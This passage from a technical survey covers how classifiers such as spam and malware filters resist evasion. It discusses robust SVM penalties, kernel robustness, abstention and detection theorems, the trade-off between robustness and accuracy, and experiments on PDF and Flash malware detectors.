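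The last condition, a single noise allowance for the whole training set, fits evasion less well. Giving each of the $m$ examples its own allowance of $c$ would permit total noise of $mc$, and Xu and colleagues regard this as too cautious for ordinary noise, which seldom shifts every example in the worst direction at once. But attackers can alter every malicious message they send, each up to the full perturbation budget. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses an SVM of this second kind, in which every example must keep its margin under its own worst-case change. For a linear classifier, the worst-case loss on each example is then

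$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - y_i g(x_i) + c\,\lVert w \rVert_*\right)$$

The same dual norm now appears inside the loss, so examples far on the correct side of the boundary add no loss. The theorem of Xu and colleagues gives the right norm for the penalty, but its $c$ is not a perturbation budget that every malicious sample can withstand. A designer has to compute $g(x)/\lVert w \rVert_*$ for the samples to find that budget.

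Similar results hold in related settings. In *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026), worst-case noise increases the absolute prediction error from $|r|$ to $|r|$ plus the noise size times the dual norm of the coefficients. In an experiment in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026), researchers replaced an SVM's usual penalty with training against uncertain features. Increasing the uncertainty had a similar effect to strengthening the penalty.

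### Which penalty suits which attack

The standard SVM penalises $\frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2$. Squaring the norm changes only the value of $C$ that gives a particular solution, so the standard SVM already suits dense $\ell_2$ attacks. For sparse attacks, the matching penalty is $\lVert w \rVert_\infty$, the largest absolute weight, which gives the infinity-norm SVM. A penalty on $\lVert w \rVert_1$ suits attacks that change every feature by up to a fixed amount.

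In the four-weight example, the $\ell_2$ penalty is 3 for the first filter and 4 for the second. The infinity-norm penalty is 3 for the first and 2 for the second. If both filters fitted the training data equally well, a standard SVM would select the first and an infinity-norm SVM would select the second, which matches the table of attack distances.

In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) use the theorem to explain earlier advice to spread weight evenly over the features so that attackers would have to change more of them. Researchers had justified this advice only by rules of thumb. A strong infinity-norm penalty spreads the weight by pushing all weights towards the same absolute value. The advice is therefore sound for sparse attacks, which Demontis and colleagues consider the realistic kind for spam and PDF malware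 and tested on both. Against dense attacks it can backfire, as in the example.

Even weights have a practical drawback, since a filter that uses every feature needs more memory and computing time, which matters on phones and embedded devices. Demontis and colleagues propose a compromise, the octagonal penalty:

$$(1 - \rho)\,\lVert w \rVert_1 + \rho\,\lVert w \rVert_\infty$$

The $\ell_1$ part drives many weights to zero and the $\ell_\infty$ part evens out the rest, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1 setting the balance. In the example, the octagonal penalty is 3 for the first filter at any $\rho$, and $8 - 6\rho$ for the second. The second filter, which has the even weights, therefore has the lower penalty only when $\rho$ exceeds 5/6.

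### Unequal error costs

Evasion alters malicious samples and leaves legitimate ones alone, so it makes sense to give the two classes different noise allowances. In *Robust Cost Sensitive Support Vector Machine*, Katsumata and Takeda (2015) let the allowance differ between training examples and showed that the resulting problem is still ordinary regularised training, with a separate error penalty for each example. Russu applies this to whole classes by replacing the SVM's single constant $C$ with separate values for errors on malicious and legitimate examples.

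If each malicious example has an allowance of $r$ and the legitimate examples have none, a malicious example needs a score of at least $1 + r\lVert w \rVert_*$ to avoid a loss, whereas a legitimate one still needs only $-1$ or less. Training therefore moves the boundary away from the malicious examples and towards the legitimate data. Russu warns that this may increase false positives.

The example shows how large the increase can be. Suppose the scores of legitimate samples follow a Gaussian distribution with mean −3 and standard deviation 1 under both filters. Lowering the threshold has the same effect as moving the boundary towards the legitimate samples.

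| Threshold | False positive rate | Weights (3, 0, 0, 0): sparse or dense change needed | Weights (2, 2, 2, 2): sparse change needed | Weights (2, 2, 2, 2): dense ($\ell_2$) change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 2.3% | 2.33 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| −2 | 16% | 2.67 | 4 | 2 |
| −3 | 50% | 3 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

Lowering the threshold from 0 to −1 multiplies the false positive rate by about 17 and gives the second filter half a unit more protection against sparse attacks. Switching from the first filter to the second adds a whole unit without raising the false positive rate. To get the same protection from the first filter, its operator would have to lower the threshold to −3 and flag half of all legitimate samples. Against dense attacks, the second filter needs the lower threshold, and it matches the first only at a false positive rate of 16%.

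Switching filters leaves the false positive rate unchanged here only because both filters give legitimate samples the same distribution of scores, which real filters may not do. Suppose the four features vary independently among legitimate samples, each with a standard deviation of 1/3. The first filter's scores still have a standard deviation of 1, but the second filter's have a standard deviation of 1.33 because it combines the variation of four features. With the mean still at −3, the second filter's false positive rate at a threshold of 0 is 1.2% rather than 0.13%. Raising its threshold to 1 brings the rate back to 0.13% but reduces the sparse change needed to evade it from 3 to 2.5, which cancels half of its advantage over the first filter. Spreading weight over more features increases false positives most when the added features vary a lot among legitimate samples and do little to separate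 the classes.

Operators often choose the final threshold separately, to meet a target such as one false positive per hundred harmless emails. This cancels any shift in the threshold caused by unequal costs. At a fixed false positive rate, unequal costs help a linear filter only if they change the direction of its weights.

### Nonlinear SVMs

A kernel SVM is a linear classifier applied to $\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is a map such that the kernel $k(x, x')$ is the inner product of $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x')$. Xu and colleagues repeat their proof in this kernel space and conclude that training a standard kernel SVM is equivalent to training against noise added to $\Phi(x_i)$, under the same conditions as before. But an attacker changes $x$ itself, and relating changes in $x$ to changes in $\Phi(x)$ raises several difficulties.

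With an RBF kernel, the training classes are separable in kernel space unless two identical examples have different labels. Separability violates the theorem's first condition, so the penalty is only an upper bound on the damage from noise.

A second gap opens between kernel space and input space. For the RBF kernel, an input change $\delta$ moves $\Phi(x)$ by a distance of

$$\sqrt{2 - 2e^{-\gamma \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2}}$$

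A classifier that withstands all noise of this size in kernel space also withstands the input change. The reverse is not true because most points near $\Phi(x)$ in kernel space do not correspond to any input. For example, the single-term score $g(x) = k(x, x_1)$, with $\gamma = 0.5$, equals 1 at $x = x_1$. An input change of length 0.1 from that point lowers the score by 0.005 and moves $\Phi(x)$ by about 0.1, but arbitrary kernel-space noise of that size could lower the score by 0.1, twenty times as much. Xu and colleagues state in an appendix that the two worst cases are equal for RBF kernels. This example contradicts that claim and shows that the kernel-space worst case is only guaranteed to be at least as bad as the input-space one. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe the kernel-space bound as often too conservative in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*.

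Under an RBF kernel, sparse and dense changes of the same $\ell_2$ length also move $\Phi(x)$ equally far, however much their $\ell_1$ sizes differ. Russu points out that changing even one feature tends to alter almost all of a sample's kernel values. A designer therefore cannot prepare an RBF classifier for sparse attacks by choosing a different norm for the penalty, as one can with a linear filter.

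Russu recommends choosing the kernel instead, with the Laplacian kernel for sparse attacks and the RBF kernel for dense ones. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, pair the kernels with $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ changes in the same way, since each kernel depends on the corresponding distance. Russu argues that the matching kernel keeps the altered sample closer to the original, but this argument is weaker than the one for linear penalties. If no feature changes by more than 1, the squared $\ell_2$ distance never exceeds the $\ell_1$ distance, so at equal $\gamma$ the RBF kernel keeps the sample at least as close, even under a sparse attack. The safer kernel therefore depends on the feature scaling and the choice of $\gamma$.

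For kernel SVMs, Russu suggests a lower penalty for errors on malicious examples, whereas a larger noise allowance for that class implies a higher one. A lower penalty lowers the cap on the weights of malicious examples, which limits how far the score can fall, but training may then misclassify more of them.

Training against kernel-space noise can still help in practice, because the upper bound holds. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to regression, which predicts a number, and measured success by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On the Abalone dataset, ordinary kernel regression scored 0.57 on clean data and −0.16 when an attacker could change every feature by up to 0.1. Training with a kernel-space noise radius of 0.01 gave 0.56 on clean data and 0.18 under attack. A radius of 0.1 raised the score under attack to 0.30 but cut the clean score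 to 0.38. The smaller radius therefore improved robustness with almost no loss on clean data, while moving to the larger one lowered the clean score by more than it raised the score under attack.

Yadav and colleagues avoid the translation problem by working in input space. For small changes, a curved score behaves like a linear one whose weights are its gradient, the list of its slopes in each feature. For a two-class model $f$ they therefore minimise

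$$\sum_i \ell_i(f(x_i)) + L\varepsilon \lVert \nabla f(x_i) \rVert_* + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert f \rVert^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is each example's perturbation budget, $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss $\ell_i$, and $\lVert f \rVert$ is the norm of $f$ in kernel space. If $f$ is linear, its gradient is $w$ everywhere and the middle term is the familiar dual-norm penalty. For a curved $f$, the penalty again depends on the kind of noise, but it controls the slope only at the training examples and becomes less accurate as $\varepsilon$ grows.

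Their experiments on images also complicate Russu's advice to lower $\gamma$, because kernels with a larger $\gamma$ (a shorter length scale) were more robust. This is consistent with the corrected bound on the fall of a kernel score, which compares different values of $\gamma$ with the weights held fixed. Retraining with a new $\gamma$ also changes the weights, and a larger $\gamma$ can enclose the data more tightly.

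Adversarial training of deep networks poses the same kind of min–max problem, but no norm of the weights exactly replaces the inner maximum. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on an equivalence for general two-class classifiers in which the penalty applies to the decision boundary itself. This penalty measures a form of the boundary's length that includes the region around the boundary as well as the line.

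## Theorems on rejection and on robustness against accuracy

The worked examples so far compare particular filters, and a better learning method might avoid their errors on legitimate samples. Several theorems address what any method can achieve under stated assumptions.

### Refusing unfamiliar test inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), the training examples and the original test inputs come from the same distribution $P$, but an attacker can inspect the trained classifier and replace any number of test inputs with others, however different from the originals. The correct labels follow a fixed function $f$ from a known class $C$. The bounds depend on the VC dimension $d$ of $C$, the largest number of points that functions in $C$ can label in every possible way. For linear filters with 1,000 features, $d$ is 1,001.

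A classifier that must label every input can have no accuracy guarantee here, because the training data may contain nothing like the new inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the classifier refuse inputs, and they simultaneously bound the share of test inputs that it accepts and mislabels and the share of the original test inputs, before any manipulation, that it would refuse. They set no limit on refusals of the attacker's inputs, since refusing all of them may be the right response.

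Their algorithm, Rejectron, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier $h$ that makes no errors on the $n$ training examples.
2. Search $C$ for a function that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\tau$ of the test inputs, refuse all inputs on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

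Suppose the harmless inputs form an interval on a line. The training set has harmless examples from 2 to 5 and malicious ones at 0 and 8, and $h$ accepts exactly the interval from 2 to 5 as harmless. An input at 6 could be harmless or malicious. If many test inputs fall between 5 and 8, Rejectron finds another interval that fits the training data and includes those inputs, so it refuses to classify them. If very few fall there, it keeps the label given by $h$, because an error would affect few inputs.

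The bound on errors follows from the fact that $f$ is itself a candidate in step 2. If $h$ still mislabelled more than a share $\tau$ of the test inputs, the search could select $f$, and the algorithm would not stop. For the bound on refusals, each round removes more than a share $\tau$ of the test inputs, so there are at most $1/\tau$ rounds. The final rule accepts every training example and compares $h$ with only a limited number of functions. A rule this simple that accepts $n$ random examples is unlikely to refuse many others from the same distribution. With high probability, and leaving out a small term,

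$$\text{errors} \leq \tau, \qquad \text{false rejections} \leq \frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{\tau n}$$

The product of the two bounds doesn't depend on $\tau$, so tightening the bound on errors loosens the bound on false rejections. With $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, limiting errors to 1% gives a false rejection bound of 35%, and limiting them to 20% gives 1.8%. The two bounds are equal at about 6%. For a linear spam filter with 1,000 words, guaranteeing at most 5% errors and 5% false rejections would take about 20 million labelled emails and as many unlabelled test emails. With the 10,000 training emails of Biggio, Fumera and Roli, the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

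Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, no learner can push the sum of errors and false rejections below the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$. When the test inputs come from $P$, the error falls much faster, roughly as $d/n$. Suppose, for example, that $k$ rare inputs each have probability $1/n$ under $P$ and exactly one of them is malicious. A training set of size $n$ misses any given one with a probability of about 37%. If the malicious input is missing, the learner cannot distinguish it from the other missing inputs. Rejecting them all falsely rejects about $0.37k/n$ of unmanipulated inputs. Accepting them as harmless gives an error rate of $1/k$ against an attacker who spreads the test inputs evenly over the $k$ rare ones. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$, the learner must accept either 0.37% false rejections or 1% errors. A larger $k$ raises the false rejection rate and lowers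 the error rate, and in the worst case, with $k$ near $\sqrt{n}$, both are of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Rejectron needs unlabelled test inputs because an attacker who finds a single error can submit it repeatedly. A refusal rule chosen from the training data alone cannot account for which error the attacker will find, but the repeated submissions form a suspicious cluster in a batch of test inputs. The batch must be large, since the number of unlabelled test inputs has to grow as $d/\tau^2$, like the number of training examples. Rejectron therefore suits a nightly scan of uploaded images better than a filter that must decide on each message immediately.

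Noisy labels impose a further limit. If the best function in $C$ errs on a share $q$ of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that the error rate and the false rejection rate both stay below $\sqrt{q/8}$. For $q = 1\%$, this limit is 3.5%.

### Later results on abstention

Step 2 of Rejectron requires a search for the function with the fewest errors, which is computationally intractable even for some simple classes. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that refusing a whole test set is no easier than refusing single inputs if the training distribution can be anything. A learner that refuses a whole test set has in effect told it apart from the training data. Klivans and colleagues turn this into a weak test for single inputs, use it repeatedly to divide the input space into regions,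 and refuse the regions where test inputs heavily outnumber training inputs.

The equivalence implies that both tasks are hard even for linear classifiers with a margin. An efficient algorithm for either would also learn DNF formulas (an OR of several ANDs), and no one has found an efficient way to do that despite decades of work. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty for linear classifiers by letting the learner choose points and ask for their labels before it sees the test set.

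Another way round is to assume a well-behaved training distribution, such as a Gaussian. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give faster algorithms under such assumptions. Their guarantee also makes the trade-off explicit. If the learner may refuse a share $r$ of training-like inputs, the errors on accepted test inputs are at most

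$$\lambda_{\text{test}} + \frac{1}{r}\left(\lambda_{\text{train}} + \text{err}_{\min}\right)$$

plus a small term. Here $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ are the training and test errors of the function with the lowest sum of the two, and $\text{err}_{\min}$ is the lowest possible training error. If both training errors are 0.1%, the second term is 20% when $r$ is 1%, 4% when $r$ is 5% and 2% when $r$ is 10%. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends abstention under arbitrary change to systems that imitate an expert and can hand control back.

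A learner can use feedback instead of a batch of test inputs. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), inputs arrive one at a time, an attacker can inject any number of extra ones, and the learner sees the correct label after each decision. The attacker therefore cannot exploit the same error for long. For a learner that knows $P$, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) gives bounds of $d^2 \log T$ expected mistakes over $T$ rounds and $6d$ refusals of clean inputs. With $d = 10$, the learner refuses at most 60 clean inputs on average, however long the run.

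The known guarantees are much weaker when $P$ is unknown. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) cites a learner by Yu and Blanchard. Over $T$ rounds, its mistakes grow as $T^{3/4}$ and its refusals of clean inputs grow slightly faster, even if the attacker fixes the injected inputs in advance. For a million rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000, ignoring constant factors.

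All these bounds count false rejections only for inputs from the original distribution, but legitimate data can change. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that unlabelled data is not enough to tell whether such a change is an attack. Suppose a detector may flag 5% of legitimate inputs, and 10% of a new batch are attacks that look like the most unusual 5% of legitimate data. The attacks and the legitimate inputs they resemble then make up 14.5% of the batch. A shift in legitimate data could produce the same batch without any attack, in which case the detector may flag only 5% of it. The detector is therefore guaranteed to catch only about 34% (5/14.5) of the attacks that a detector with full information would catch.

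### Detection at twice the distance

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a reject option at most doubles the perturbation budget a classifier can withstand, if computing time is unlimited. This limit holds even though refusing a suspicious input seems simpler than naming its true class.

In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that can reject an input instead of labeling it. It is robust at an input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within distance $\varepsilon$. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. The new classifier runs the detector on a possibly altered input $\hat{x}$ and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all inputs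 within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that input.

The search always succeeds when $\hat{x}$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, because it covers $x$. Any input it finds is within $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ of $x$, and the detector correctly labels every input it accepts within that distance. The argument resembles the proof that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

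Nobody knows how to do this search efficiently for neural networks in general, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. But the construction needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does, because adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and still do much worse on new ones. A claim of a very robust detector should therefore be as surprising as a claim of a classifier with the same robust accuracy at half the distance. This inference would weaken if someone found a way to gain robustness from extra computation alone, a possibility that Tramèr leaves open.

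Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier much more robust than the best known at the time. One detector reportedly had a robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best actual classifier reached 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks later broke several of them. For models with proven robustness, the results closely matched the factor of two. A classifier had 39% at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255.

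A converse theorem shows that rejecting every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of the decision boundary turns a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector also rejects unmanipulated inputs near the boundary, so its clean accuracy falls to the robust accuracy of the original classifier.

Both proofs require a true distance, which is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches, which cover part of an image, is not a true distance. Neither is the effort of an attacker who can add objects to a PDF file but not remove them. The factor of two therefore does not limit what class enclosure can gain against such an attacker.

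### Why refusing a barely changed input should cost more

Tramèr's definition lets a detector refuse any altered input without penalty, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that refusals cause practical problems. If a self-driving car refuses to read a slightly altered speed limit sign, a person may have to take over for no benefit, since the classifier could have read the sign correctly. A heavily altered sign may be unreadable, and then refusing is better than guessing. One existing detector did well on Tramèr's measure for handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.4, but for 99.3% of the test images it refused some change of at most 0.02.

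Chen and colleagues therefore assign a loss to refusing an input that has moved a distance $r$, and this loss never increases with $r$. Their step loss is 1 up to a distance $\alpha_0\varepsilon$ and 0 beyond it. Their ramp loss is

$$\ell^{\text{rej}}(r) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^t$$

With $t = 1$, the loss for rejecting an input is 1 if the input is unaltered, 0.75 if the change uses a quarter of the budget, and 0 if it uses the full budget. The loss for a wrong label is always 1. The total robust loss is the average, over the test inputs, of the greatest loss an attacker can cause with a change within the budget.

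Their main theorem concerns a classifier that rejects every input within a band around the decision boundary of a base classifier. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the base classifier labels every unmanipulated input correctly, with each input more than 6 levels from the boundary. If the band extends 2 levels to each side, an attacker must move an input by more than 4 levels to have it rejected and by more than 8 to have it mislabeled.

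| Width of the band on each side | Largest change that always keeps the correct label | Largest change that never gives a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 |

Each extra level of band width means an attacker must change an input by one more level to get it mislabeled, but by one less to get it refused. With a budget of 8 and no band, an attacker could cause an input just over 6 levels from the boundary to be mislabeled, for a loss of 1. With a band of 2, the worst outcome is a refusal after a change of about 4, which gives a ramp loss of 0.5 with $t = 1$ and a step loss of zero with $\alpha_0 = 0.5$. In real data, some unmanipulated inputs lie inside the band, and refusing them incurs the full loss.

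Chen and colleagues prove that their bound is tight, since for some data no other classifier does better. If rejecting altered inputs carries no penalty, a rejection band half as wide as the perturbation budget gives the same factor of two as Tramèr's theorem.

### A case where accuracy and robustness conflict

A classifier with a reject option can avoid wrong labels for inputs near the boundary. A classifier that must always answer may have to ignore useful information to be robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. There are also many weak features, each following a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation 1.

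With 10,000 weak features and $\mu = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51% of the time. Their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who may change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the average then has the correct sign only 0.1% of the time. The same attacker cannot change the sign of the first feature.

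| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| First feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Any classifier with at least 96% clean accuracy | 96% or more | At most 76% |
| Any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy | 99% or more | At most 19% |

The last two rows come from a theorem that holds even with unlimited training data:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \leq \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{clean error}$$

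An attacked input from class +1 whose first feature is correct has a first feature of +1 and weak features typical of class −1. An unmanipulated input from class −1 whose first feature is incorrect looks exactly the same, so no classifier can label both correctly. When $p$ is 95%, the attacked kind is 19 times as common as the unmanipulated kind, so a classifier can gain 19 percentage points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gives up.

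The attacked inputs here are indistinguishable samples, so enclosing the classes more tightly cannot help. A reject option does not help either, because a detector that labels the rare unmanipulated inputs correctly gives the attacked inputs that same label, which is wrong for them. Tramèr uses the reduction to extend results like this to detectors in general, but states that the budget for detectors is half the original budget, when the reduction gives twice the original.

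Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate two sources of robust error:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unmanipulated inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within the perturbation budget of the decision boundary. The equation is true by definition and does not by itself imply a conflict between accuracy and robustness, since a classifier may be able to make both terms small.

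In their example of a conflict, inputs are spread evenly over a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A perfectly accurate classifier has a natural error of 0, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong on half the inputs and has no boundary, so both its errors are 50%. If the stripes were ten times as wide, only about a fifth of the inputs would lie within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so the accurate classifier would have a robust error of about 20% and be better on both measures.

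The decomposition leads to a training method called TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(f(X)Y) + \max_{\lVert X' - X\rVert \leq \varepsilon} \phi\left(\frac{f(X)f(X')}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is a loss such as the hinge loss. The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises a change in the score between an input and its altered version, which pushes the boundary away from the data whether or not the label is correct. In the stripe example, a very large $\lambda$ leads to the accurate classifier and a very small one to the constant classifier.

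### Are the classes of real images separated?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on common image datasets. They call a distribution $r$-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. On such a distribution, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible input is perfectly accurate and withstands changes smaller than $r$, because the changed input is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other.

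They then measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between images of different classes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Usual perturbation budget | Closest pair in the training set | Closest test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
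| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than twice the usual budget, except those involving a few duplicate or very noisy images in the last two datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods rather than from the tasks themselves, since these methods produce robust networks that fit the training images far better than new ones. They note that the example of Tsipras and colleagues violates separation, because Gaussian features can take any value and the first feature is sometimes wrong.

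However, the theorem requires the classes themselves to be separated, and the measurements cover only a finite sample of images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but it matters more than they suggest. Suppose we drew 60,000 inputs from Tsipras and colleagues' example, with 10,000 weak features. Any two inputs would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, and the theorem requires a separation of only 0.12 for the attack in that example. The sample would therefore pass the test, even though no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on the distribution. So the measurements rule out conflicts caused by nearly identical images with different labels, but not conflicts caused by many weak features. Yang and colleagues also built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, which shows that networks can represent such classifiers,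 but they left open how to train them.

Flexible classifiers avoid the conflict between robustness and accuracy that comes from restricting the shape of the boundary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that, without such restrictions, the distance between the most robust boundary and the most accurate one is at most of order $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, depending on how regular the most accurate boundary is. For a fixed distribution, the loss of accuracy therefore shrinks towards zero with the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. This is compatible with the example of Tsipras and colleagues, where the budget is small for each feature but as large as the gap between the class means.

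## Experiments on spam and malware filters

None of these theorems predicts how much a particular defence will reduce a filter's accuracy on real email or malware. To measure this, researchers train filters with and without the defence, attack both and count the errors. They often compare the filters at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, so any loss of accuracy appears as more missed spam or malware rather than more misclassified legitimate samples.

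### The cost at a fixed false positive rate

Suppose a filter gives harmless files an average score of 0 and malicious files an average of 4. Scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 2.33, the filter flags 1% of harmless files and detects 95% of malicious ones. A defence then makes the filter harder to evade but lowers the average malicious score to 3.5. If the operator keeps the false positive rate at 1%, detection of unaltered malware falls to 88%. To keep detecting 95%, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 1.83, which would flag 3.4% of harmless files.

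Both outcomes reflect the same loss of accuracy. When researchers fix the false positive rate, the loss appears as a drop in the detection of unaltered malware. An unchanged false positive rate therefore doesn't show that the defence leaves legitimate samples unaffected.

Researchers usually set the classification threshold with hindsight. To report detection at a given false positive rate, they use the test data to plot the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. An operator has to choose the threshold before new files arrive and may get more false positives than planned.

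The threshold also affects which attacks succeed, since a malicious file may evade a filter that flags 0.1% of harmless files but not the same filter set to flag 1%. For this reason, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes running the MalGuise attack at three false positive rates and training on the files that evaded detection from all three runs.

*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors that admits only those with a low false positive rate. In one track, a detector must flag at most 1% of a set of harmless apps. The organisers then measure detection when the attacker may change 0, 25, 50 or 100 features, and the result at 100 decides the winner. A detector that catches 80% of malware at all four levels would therefore beat one that catches 97% of unaltered malware and 79% after 100 changes. This gives designers an incentive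 to trade detection of unaltered malware for robustness.

### Enclosing legitimate email and PDF files

In 2015, Biggio and colleagues tested their combination of a two-class SVM with one-class models, which they call one-and-a-half-class classification. For spam, they used the first 5,000 emails of TREC 2007, a public collection, and kept the 500 most informative words as features. The two-class SVM was linear and the one-class SVMs had RBF kernels. Attackers could change a limited number of words, by adding words typical of legitimate email or misspelling words typical of spam. For malware, they used 2,000 PDF files, with counts of 114 keywords as features and RBF kernels for all the SVMs. Attackers could only add keywords to these files.

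In both experiments, the researchers trained on half of the data and tested on the other half, averaging the results over five random splits. They measured performance as the detection rate averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 1%.

On unaltered spam, the two-class SVM and the combination both did very well, while the one-class models detected very little, as expected from the example with 100 features. Once attackers changed words, the two-class SVM's detection rate dropped sharply and the combination's declined more slowly.

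On PDF files, the one-class models did somewhat better without an attack than they had on spam, and they overtook the two-class SVM once attackers had added enough keywords. The combination of one-class and two-class models did best under attack, but its tighter boundary made it slightly worse than the two-class SVM at detecting unaltered malware at these low false positive rates.

The combination avoids much of the trouble that many features cause because its final model encloses three scores instead of 500 words. It can also catch attacks that push a score past the usual range for legitimate emails. If legitimate emails score between −3 and −1 on the two-class SVM, an email stuffed with good words might score −8, and the final model would flag it.

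Biggio and colleagues tested the filters against attackers with full and limited knowledge. With full knowledge, the attacker followed the slope of the combined score and so took the enclosure into account. With limited knowledge, the attacker trained a substitute filter on a sample one fifth the size of the original training set, labelled with the real filter's decisions. The filters ranked the same in both cases. However, the slope of an RBF score is almost zero far from the data, so a gradient attack can get stuck there and make a filter look safer than it is. Biggio and colleagues recommend starting the attack from several points and keeping the best result, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

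### Malicious scripts in PDF and Flash files

Russu applied the same idea to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. A forest's score changes in jumps, so a designer cannot limit its slope with a penalty on weights. Russu instead trained a one-class SVM on harmless files and used a second one-class SVM to combine the first SVM's score with the forest's.

The first dataset held 17,826 PDF files containing JavaScript, and the second held 6,776 Flash files containing ActionScript, a related language. The features were the 100 most informative function calls or classes in each dataset. Russu fixed the false positive rate at 0.2% for JavaScript and 1% for ActionScript. Each test set held 30% of its dataset's files, so these rates allow about three false positives among about 1,570 harmless PDF files and 13 among about 1,330 harmless Flash files.

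Without an attack, the combination detected about as much malware as the best forest. Russu then simulated a mimicry attack, which adds the function calls of harmless files to each malicious one. The forest was very vulnerable, especially on Flash, where Russu added calls from at most six harmless files, compared with up to 50 for JavaScript. The combination was much less vulnerable because the one-class SVM flagged the altered files as unusual.

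This attack copied calls from harmless files without checking the one-class SVM's score, and the copied calls helped to make the modified files unusual. An attacker who knew about this defence could try to add just enough calls for the forest to classify the file as harmless. Russu leaves more sophisticated attacks to future work.

### What adapting the attack changes

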